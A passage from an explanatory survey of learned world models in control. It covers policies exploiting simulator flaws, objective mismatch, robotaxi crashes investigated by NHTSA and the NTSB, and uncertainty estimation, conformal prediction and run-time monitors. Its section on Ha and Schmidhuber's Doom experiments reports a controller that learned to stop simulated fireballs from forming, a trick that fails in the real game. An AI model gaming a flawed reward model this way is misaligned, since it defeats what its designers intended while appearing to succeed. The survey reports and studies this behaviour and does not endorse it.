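A separate test on small artificial systems isolates the cause. You et al. built pairs of systems in which the model had nearly the same error on the data, about 0.64. The planner found the best plan, with zero excess cost, when the actions kept the state within the region covered by the data, but the average excess cost was 11.9 when the actions could take the state outside that region. The excess cost was also zero whenever the system was linear, because a linear model that is right on the data remains right elsewhere.

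This is good evidence that low held-out error doesn't guarantee good control, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The preprint reports only three seeds per setting, and You and colleagues attribute part of the differences on PushT to one weak seed. All the PushT models compared had reached a similarly low loss, so the study doesn't show that a badly trained model would have done as well. The preprint also presents the near-zero correlation as a consequence of its theory, but the proof shows only that held-out error doesn't limit the error elsewhere. The two errors could still be correlated in practice, for instance if better training improved predictions everywhere.

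The theory introduces its linear assumptions later, when it breaks the gap down into quantities an engineer could calculate. It assumes that the latent state follows a linear equation plus an error that grows at most in proportion to the distance from the data. The resulting bound is very loose. In the artificial system with an excess cost of 11.9, the bound was 564.

### Policies that exploit a simulated world

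The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive in a scenario from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs across a room. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a recurrent network to predict what happens next, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions.

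*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes early experiments in which the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the network's internal memory as input, which made it easier to find movements that disturbed the simulation.

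Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the network added to its predictions. With very little, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained in that version usually got the maximum score of 2,100 time steps in the simulation, but did worse than random play in the real game. More randomness made the simulation's flaws harder for policies to exploit. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports a policy that survived for an average of 918 steps in a more random simulation but lasted longer in the real game, averaging 1,092 steps, where 750 counted as solving the task.

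In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of deliberately making the model wrong. Their method trains five models on different parts of the data, and a policy that can adapt to any of them in one small update. The policy is meant to learn what the models agree on and use the update to handle their disagreements. For the test, they added a bias to every predicted state in the half-cheetah task, drawing a new bias for each model in each round of training.

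When the bias could be as large as 0.5 or 1.0, Clavera and colleagues' policy still learned to run forwards, while ME-TRPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on several models without the adaptation step, failed to learn. But the researchers redrew the bias in every round, so no single flaw lasted long enough for a policy to specialise in it. A real model's mistakes, like the vanishing fireballs, persist until somebody retrains it, so this test is better evidence that the method tolerates bad predictions than that it keeps a policy from exploiting them.

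Clavera and colleagues also use exploitation to collect data where a model is wrong. They run a policy adapted to that model in the real environment, because such a policy tends to exploit the model's particular flaws. In their experiments, this improved performance by 12% on half-cheetah and 11% on a walking task. These experiments were all in simulation, where a failed attempt does no damage. On a car or in a chemical plant, collecting data this way would mean deliberately carrying out the actions whose outcomes the model is most likely to have predicted wrongly.

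### When a better model controls worse

Engineers usually train a model to make accurate one-step predictions, but the planner uses it to get the highest reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and measured it on 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah. Models that predicted recordings of expert control more accurately tended to earn more reward. Accuracy on data that covered the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward. A model can improve its average accuracy on such data by better predicting states that the controller never visits, which doesn't help the controller.

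Lambert and colleagues then looked for a model that predicts well but controls badly. They started with a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176. An optimiser adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions on validation data less likely. The reward fell to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. When they compared the two models along an expert's trajectory, the planned actions were similar except around one moment.

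The validation data came from the controller's own earlier runs, so even a test on relevant data can miss an error that ruins control. But an optimiser searched for this error, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such errors. Objective mismatch is also broader than model exploitation, because a model can fail to distinguish two plans at a crucial moment without making either look especially attractive.

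Wang and colleagues propose a test for decision-critical errors, which are model errors that change a safety-relevant decision. The tester fixes the current state and a set of candidate plans, then uses a reference model to make safety judgements, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest. The tester repeats this with the model being tested. If any judgements differ, the error is decision-critical.

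In this example, the car is again 12 m behind the bus, the bus brakes at full force, and a plan is feasible only if it leaves a final gap of at least 2 m. The table gives the final gap for three plans under the true dynamics and two imperfect models. A negative gap means a collision.

| Plan | True final gap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | 12 m | 14 m | 12 m |
| Brake fully after 0.5 s | 4.5 m | 6.5 m | 4.5 m |
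| Brake fully after 1 s | −3 m | −1 m | 3 m |

Both models have an average error of 2 m. Model A's predictions are wrong for every plan, but a planner using them still accepts and rejects the right plans and ranks them correctly. Model B's predictions are exactly right for two plans, but they lead the planner to accept the plan that ends in a collision. The planner may well choose that plan if it also penalises lost progress.

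Whether an error counts as critical depends on which judgements the tester lists. Wang and colleagues include the smallest predicted safety margin, so Model A's error is critical too, because Model A overstates every gap. They therefore require testers to report which judgement changed, along with the planner, the horizon and what happened when the machine acted.

The set of candidate plans matters as much. Suppose the planner also considers braking fully after 0.75 s, which would actually leave a gap of 0.75 m. Model A predicts 2.75 m, so the planner wrongly accepts the plan as feasible, although the same error didn't affect which of the original three plans it judged feasible. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences is likely to find cases like this, even if the model passed every test on a short list of plans.

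## How have wrong predictions led to crashes?

A wrong prediction can cause a crash by delaying the right action until there is too little time or distance left. Suppose a car is 12 m behind a bus, both are travelling at 15 m/s, and both brake equally hard. Their braking distances cancel, so if the car begins to brake *t* seconds after the bus, the gap once both have stopped is 12 − 15*t* metres. The car must therefore begin braking within 0.8 s, the time it takes to cover the gap at its current speed. If worn tyres limit the car's braking to 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 m to stop instead of 18.75 m, and the deadline falls to 0.55 s.

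Now suppose the car's software wrongly calculates that the bus is still moving at 15 m/s. It predicts a constant gap of 12 m and has no reason to brake. The true gap is 11.9 m after 0.2 s, 11.5 m after 0.4 s and still 10.1 m at the deadline, so a filter that trusts its model too much may hardly react to the difference. Beyond the deadline, the speed of the impact rises steeply:

| Delay before full braking | Result |
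|---|---|
| 0 s | The car stops 12 m behind the bus |
| 0.5 s | It stops 4.5 m behind |
| 0.8 s | It stops just as it touches the bus |
| 0.85 s | It hits the bus at 3 m/s |
| 1 s | It hits at a closing speed of 6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | It hits at 9 m/s |
| 2 s | It hits at 12 m/s, before it has begun to brake |

### Cruise and the articulated bus

A robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, made this kind of mistake in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. (Cruise's better-known crash with a pedestrian came that October.) Carmakers in the United States have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes their filings. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise described what happened:

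1. An articulated city bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the robotaxi, which had no driver. The software detected both the front and the rear section.
2. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front section.
3. The bus began to slow down.
4. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward with the traffic, and that the rear section would follow it.
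5. The robotaxi began to brake too late and ran into the back of the bus.

Cruise's software had no new readings of the articulated bus's front section, so it relied on a prediction, as any tracker does when its view of an object is blocked. It assumed that the rear section would follow the front, which is reasonable because the two are joined. But the joint also means that if the rear is slowing down, the front almost certainly is too. The software gave more weight to the predicted motion of the front section than to the braking of the rear section directly ahead.

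Cruise gave no speeds, distances or braking times in the filing, so readers can't calculate how late the braking was. It traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and identified 300 affected systems. It updated all the affected cars two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same fault. Cruise said the problem would not recur, but didn't describe the change or how it had tested it.

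### Waymo and the towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, so the pickup's steered wheels were at the back. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo explained that turned wheels on the rearmost axle can hold a towed vehicle at an angle to the tow truck. The truck was driving straight along a turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane came up from behind, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

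Waymo attributed the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, but didn't publish the predicted path. The model may have expected the pickup to move along its long axis. If the pickup was travelling at 10 m/s and sat at an angle of 15° to the road, such a model would predict that it was also moving left at 2.6 m/s. It would then predict that a pickup sticking out by 1 m would clear the lane in 0.4 s. A model that expected the pickup to swing back into line behind the truck would also predict that the lane was about to clear, and in both cases replanning would repeat the error.

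The second collision matters because both cars ran the same software. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and such pickups may well be rare on the road, but every Waymo car that came up behind one was likely to make the same error. Two human drivers in a row would be less likely to misjudge it in the same way.

Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo began installing a software update nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall of 444 vehicles in February, after several discussions with NHTSA.

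### The Uber crash in Tempe

In a more serious case, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, had access to the recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's classifications and predictions second by second.

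The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

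The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (72 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two previous paths |
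| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Software needs at least two positions of the same object to detect that somebody is walking across the road. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it had only one. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 5 m sideways between the second and second-to-last rows of the table, but the software never predicted that she would keep moving across the road.

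The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 s and 2.5 s before impact, the classification had stayed the same long enough to give the software a little history, but it still predicted movement along the lane because that was the goal it had assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing only from measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

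Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 s before it would have reached the woman. The radar had detected her 3.5 s before braking had to start. Because of its earlier wrong predictions, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 s before impact, when the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits.

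The car might still have stopped in time with harder braking. The Tempe police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At its speed at that moment, it would have needed just under 21 m to stop, and about 22 m remained. The calculation doesn't include the time that brakes take to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

The car didn't brake for the emergency. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, not if it would only make the collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 s before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

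Other safeguards had also failed or were missing. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking down towards her phone for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing inattention. It also found that the pedestrian's drug impairment and crossing outside a crosswalk contributed, as did insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

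Uber had also arranged for the car's own Volvo collision-avoidance system to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

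The wrong prediction was one of several failures, and an alert operator or a working emergency brake might still have prevented the death. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

A car can also drive into danger after detecting it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit came to a flooded section that was too deep to cross. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

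Waymo didn't explain why the car continued, and different errors could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a planner estimates a 10% chance that the water will disable the car and sets the penalty for that at 100. It sets the penalty for stopping at 12, because on a fast road another vehicle might hit the car from behind. Driving on has an expected penalty of 10, so the car continues. If the true chance is 50%, the planner has misjudged the depth of the water or its effect on the car, which is an error in the state estimate or the dynamics model. If 10% is right but the penalty for disabling the car should be 500, the error is in the objective.

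On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The next recall concerned motorway construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

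A passenger can't tell these two errors apart. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo car that entered a construction zone in May, described signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The software might have missed the cones, or it might have detected them but treated merging traffic as the greater danger. Waymo addressed both possibilities by updating the software between 16 and 29 June to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began to resume motorway service on 25 June.

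### California's freeway ban

The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

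The ban covers passenger service and driverless tests. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, published after Waymo had filed two further recalls on 19 November, still describes the ban as in force.

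One of those recalls covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The final remedy was still in development in November, according to *Waymo corrige el software de sus robotaxis*, an Argentine news report from La Opinión. The other covers poor responses to police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. Waymo completed the software update for that fault on 6 November, and La Opinión cites trade media that linked the fault to one crash.

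Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the closed-lane recall covered more than 4,400 cars. He counts at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo updated its software to reduce the risk. He writes that three more cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later. The DMV dates its three-car incident to 5 November, before the update, so these may be separate events or one of the dates may be wrong. Wilkins also quotes a description of the defect as a failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes. He credits the quote to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall notice.

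These incidents are evidence that the June remedy was incomplete. The remedy changed both recognition and priorities, and the incidents don't show which change fell short. The June recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved the fifth and sixth generations. A company's statement that an update has fixed a fault is weak evidence until the cars have encountered the same situation many times.

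### Which kinds of error do the cases support?

The table uses Wang and colleagues' categories to sort the cases into errors in the state, the dynamics, the objective and the execution. The sorting is an interpretation, because the filings don't use these categories.

| Case | Kind of error | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise and the bus, 2023 | State (the motion of the hidden front section), which led to a wrong prediction for the whole bus | The speeds, the gap and the delay in braking |
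| Waymo and the pickup, 2023 | Dynamics | The path that the software predicted |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | State (wrong classes, lost history), dynamics (movement along the lane) and objective (no value on a less severe crash) | How far a correct prediction alone would have helped |
| Waymo and the flood, April 2026 | Objective or dynamics, or a wrong estimate of the water's depth | Why the car continued |
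| Waymo in construction zones, April and May 2026 | State, objective or both | Which one applied in each event |
| Waymo in closed lanes, October and November 2026 | State, and possibly objective | Why the June remedy didn't prevent it |

The pickup case is the only one described purely as a wrong prediction of motion. In the Cruise case, a better estimate of what the bus was already doing would have corrected the prediction. The construction-zone recall includes no report of a mispredicted movement, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence about predictive models in the narrow sense.

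None of the cases clearly involves an execution error. Uber's one-second delay in braking comes closest, but the software was designed to include this delay, and it reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### What the filings leave out

The filings provide little information about learned models. In all four NHTSA filings, the defect-cause field is empty or marked "not reported", and none of the descriptions mentions a neural network. Cruise's wrong inference about the front of the bus could have come from a trained network or from an engineer's equation. In the Uber case, discarding the tracking history and assigning goals by class were design choices that could have done the same harm whether the classifier was trained or hand-written.

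The companies also wrote the descriptions themselves. A company knows its software best, but it has reasons to describe a fault as narrow and already fixed. The NTSB's investigators worked from the recorded data, so they could separate the classification, the prediction and the braking rule.

All of these cases involve cars on public roads. NHTSA's defect reports cover only motor vehicles and their equipment, so a similar failure in a factory robot or a chemical plant wouldn't appear in them. The car cases give no basis for estimating the risk in such systems, which have different hazards and often more time to react.

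The filings also don't show how often predictions fail. In its June recall, Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones but not how many zones its cars had passed correctly. Wrong predictions that had no consequences don't appear in the filings.

Overall crash rates don't show how often a car's predictions are wrong. A car can have a low crash rate because its predictions are rarely wrong, or because it leaves enough room and brakes early enough to recover when they are. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Potter notes that Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

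## Can the agent tell when its model is wrong?

If a controller detects in time that a prediction is unreliable, it can slow the machine or hand over to a simpler system. It can look for signs of uncertainty in the model before the machine acts, and compare the prediction with sensor readings afterwards.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a car has recorded nine buses approaching a stop in the same way, and three of them braked. The best estimate of the chance that the next bus will brake is one third, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. After 9,000 recordings, the standard error is 0.5 points. Uncertainty that shrinks with more data is called epistemic. The model still can't predict whether the next bus will brake, and this remaining uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, is called aleatoric.

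The boundary between them depends on the model's inputs. If the camera also shows whether anyone is waiting at the stop, some of the apparent randomness becomes predictable.

A controller has to respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. A longer gap protects the car against random braking, and a good model can help calculate its length. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the predicted probabilities may be wrong, so that calculation is unreliable.

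### Variance and disagreement

A Gaussian process estimates epistemic uncertainty from the distance between a new situation and the recorded ones. With a single, noise-free recording, the standard deviation of its prediction is

s√(1 − r²),  where r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

Here *s* is the standard deviation before any data, *d* is the distance to the recording, and the length scale *ℓ* sets how far the recording remains informative. Suppose the car has measured its maximum braking once, at 15 m/s, and that *s* is 3 m/s² and *ℓ* is 5 m/s. The standard deviation is 0.6 m/s² at a speed of 16 m/s, 2.4 at 20 m/s and 3.0 at 30 m/s, where the recording has almost no influence.

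These values depend on *ℓ*. With *ℓ* at 50 m/s, the standard deviation at 30 m/s would be only 0.9 m/s². Engineers usually fit *ℓ* to the data, but if all the data come from situations where braking changes smoothly with speed, the fitted value will be too large for a road with patches of ice.

An ensemble, such as the five networks in PETS, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between its members. If each network predicts a mean and a variance, the total variance is the average of the predicted variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of the predicted means, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

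Suppose that on a familiar road, five networks predict that the bus will brake at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s², each with a standard deviation of 2.8. The standard deviation of the five means is only 0.06, so nearly all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. On snow, the same networks predict 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 5.0 m/s². The standard deviation of the means is then about 1.7, a sign that the data don't determine the answer.

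Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can share an error. If no recorded bus braked hard, all five networks may predict gentle braking. If the recordings contain a systematic mistake, like the halved positions that Tian and colleagues found in the Wall data, every network can learn it. Training each network on a different resample doesn't help, because every resample contains the same mistake. Networks of the same design may also extrapolate the same way, as the sigmoid networks in early plant controllers did.

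*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five latent models, trained with different random seeds, ranks their predictions by error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random, which the paper calls inconclusive. This is a serious weakness for planning, because a sampling planner also evaluates many actions that a trained policy would never take. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

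### When a rollout drifts back to familiar states

Disagreement can also disappear during a rollout while the error keeps growing. Berger and colleagues found this in the recurrent state-space model, which PlaNet and Dreamer use. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "cheetah", hopping on one leg and running on two. They trained on each task with five random seeds, for a million steps per run, and tested versions with continuous and discrete latent states.

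The researchers then trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state, and used their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. From 50-step rollouts of each trained agent, they selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each state, which gave 500 samples per time step for each group across the five training runs. To measure the error, they trained a decoder to convert latent states into body positions, and compared the decoded positions with those that the same actions produced in the simulator.

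In rollouts from familiar states, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of the familiar rollouts, even though the error kept growing. When a new image corrected the model's latent state before every prediction, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the large initial error from unfamiliar states declined.

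Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an attractor, a set of latent states towards which the model's predictions drift. These states were common in training, so the five networks agree about what follows them. In a car, a rollout that began on ice could gradually turn into a rollout on a dry road. The later predictions would be right for a dry road, which is familiar from training, so disagreement would be low. When an ensemble that predicted physical quantities directly started from an unfamiliar state in a similar running task, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so it still gave a warning.

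The drift also made uncorrected rollouts systematically overestimate the reward, while predictions from corrected states were accurate. The researchers compared predicted and simulated rewards over 1,000 starting states per training run, or 5,000 samples per time step for each setting. The overestimates probably arose because a trained agent's familiar states are mostly ones in which it is doing well, so a rollout that drifts towards them predicts success. A policy trained on such rollouts could learn to rely on recoveries that don't happen on the real machine.

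The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that error and disagreement diverge. It comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues say readers should treat as observations rather than definitive findings. They plot the effect sizes as curves but don't give numbers. They suspect, but haven't tested, that the drift comes from the way these models learn their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't fix it. The link to high rewards may also hold only for tasks that give a reward at every step.

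The researchers chose the unfamiliar states because disagreement there was unusually high, so part of its later fall would probably have happened even without an attractor. This selection effect doesn't explain the rollouts from familiar states, where the error grew without any rise in disagreement.

A test on another type of model gave partial support. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that predicted trajectories moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but its results didn't establish the combination of signs it had defined in advance as indicating an attractor.

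### Checking predictions against the sensors

The prediction residual, the difference between a prediction and the later sensor reading, can reveal errors that all the networks share. To judge whether a residual is too large, the software divides it by its expected standard deviation. It can also sum the squares of these ratios over several readings to reveal small errors that persist.

The overconfident Kalman filter from earlier starts with an estimated gap of 12 m and a variance of 0.04, while the radar repeatedly reads the true gap of 10 m. The first residual is −2 m and its expected variance is 1.04, so the ratio of the residual to its standard deviation is −1.96. A correct filter would produce a ratio at least this far from zero about one time in twenty, so this residual alone is weak evidence of an error. After four readings, the squared ratios add up to 13.8, and a correct filter's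 sum would exceed 13.3 only 1% of the time. At ten readings a second, this check detects the problem in about 0.4 s, but that uses up half the time the car has to start braking.

A residual also gives little evidence of how well the model predicts the effects of actions the car hasn't taken. While the car holds a steady speed on an icy road, the model's predictions may match every reading. The error in its braking predictions shows up only once the car brakes, and by then the planner may already have relied on the wrong stopping distance.

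Some errors never appear in the residual because the sensors can't detect them, as with the overheating wax and the colour camera. Falsified sensor data can also go undetected if they match the model's predictions.

In other cases, the evidence is in the image but has little effect on the residual. Mao, Dai and colleagues point out in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models* (2024) that a shift of a few pixels in a car's position can mean a collision, yet barely change the average error over the whole image. They instead separate the image into objects and measure the distance between each object's predicted and true centres.

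A large residual can also be harmless. For example, a model that predicts the average of several possible outcomes will be wrong whichever one occurs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) notes that an error score based on one predicted outcome may penalise normal variation, while an uncertainty score does not take the observed outcome into account. Its method scores how well the observed outcome fits the whole predicted distribution. Detecting simple sensor faults may not require any of these scores, since a separate check can detect a frozen camera, for instance.

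### Conformal prediction

Neither disagreement nor a residual directly gives a margin with a known miss rate. Conformal prediction calculates one from the model's past errors. For the predicted gap to the bus one second ahead, it works as follows:

1. The engineers choose an acceptable miss rate *α*, say 20%.
2. They run the trained model on nine new drives, take one prediction from each and measure its error. In order of size, the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9 m.
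3. With *M* errors, they take the one with rank (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is 1.1 m.
4. On the next drive, if the model predicts a gap of 10 m, the software reports a range from 8.9 to 11.1 m.

If the new drive is of the same kind as the nine others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 1.1 m only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve, but a bad model gets a wide margin. To lower the miss rate to 5%, the engineers would need at least 19 drives instead of nine.

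The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Errors from successive moments of one drive usually violate this condition because they are related, and a change in the weather usually violates it too. A planner can also violate it by picking a plan from thousands because the model is too optimistic about it. Errors that engineers measured in ordinary driving don't represent the model's error on that plan.

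Even when the condition holds, the miss rate is an average over all kinds of drives. If buses brake hard in 5% of drives, the margin could be too small in all of those and large enough in the rest, and the overall miss rate would still be only 5%.

### Adapting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the margin after each prediction. At step *t*, the software sets the margin using a working miss rate *α_t* instead of the target *α*. It then updates that rate:

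α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and *η* is the step size. With a target of 10% and *η* at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next margin. A correct range raises it by 0.005, so nine correct ranges offset one miss.

This rule controls the long-run miss rate without assuming exchangeability. Adding up the first *T* updates gives

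average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(ηT).

The working rate can't move far below 0% or above 100%. If it reaches 0% or lower, the software reports an unlimited range, which can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it reaches 100% or higher, the software reports an empty range, which always misses, so the rate falls. If the working rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate after 1,000 predictions is therefore within 1.9 percentage points of the target, whatever the data.

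The guarantee covers the long-run share of misses and doesn't make any particular moment safe. In quiet traffic, the rule narrows the margin until about 10% of the ranges miss, so the margin may be very small when a bus suddenly brakes. If the working rate is then 10%, it takes three misses in a row to produce an unlimited range. That takes 0.3 s when the model predicts 0.1 s ahead. If it predicts one second ahead, the software can't detect even the first miss until a second has passed, after the car's 0.8 s deadline.

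A wide prediction range prevents a collision only if the planner uses it as a safety margin and still has a safe action available.

### Monitors for learned world models

A run-time monitor turns signals like these into an alarm while the machine operates. Its detection rate is the share of failures that trigger the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates.

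Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for signs that a predicted video has stopped following the real dynamics. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals that need no extra training:

- The model turns its predicted latent state into an image and encodes that image again. A large change suggests that the prediction doesn't correspond to a scene the encoder can represent.
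- The model builds each prediction in several refinement steps. If the result keeps changing in the later steps, the current state and action provide little guidance.
- The model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise. Large differences suggest that longer rollouts will diverge.

Fast scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divided each one by the amount of motion in the scene. Over about 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The table gives each signal's score on two kinds of failure. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

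| Signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Change after re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Change between refinement steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Difference between random samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The three signals add little for detecting bad rollouts, since the amount of motion alone did about as well. They are more useful for detecting when the model ignores the action, which leaves a planner with no basis for choosing between actions. Hansen and Wang aggregated the scores by task and didn't report detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how well an alarm would work at a given moment. Differences between random samples can also reflect aleatoric uncertainty, since a good model should sometimes predict that the bus brakes and sometimes that it doesn't.

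The re-encoding signal helped the researchers choose new training data. Working entirely in simulation, they collected 50 trajectories for each of ten new tasks, retrained the model on them and used it for planning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner scored 0.325 when the signal guided data collection, compared with 0.228 when the data came from random actions and 0.362 when it came from expert behaviour.

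*MEND* (2026) also tries to find which part of a prediction is wrong. In its tests, a few image patches accounted for a disproportionate share of the error. Its best detection score on two environments was 0.80, on the same scale as the table.

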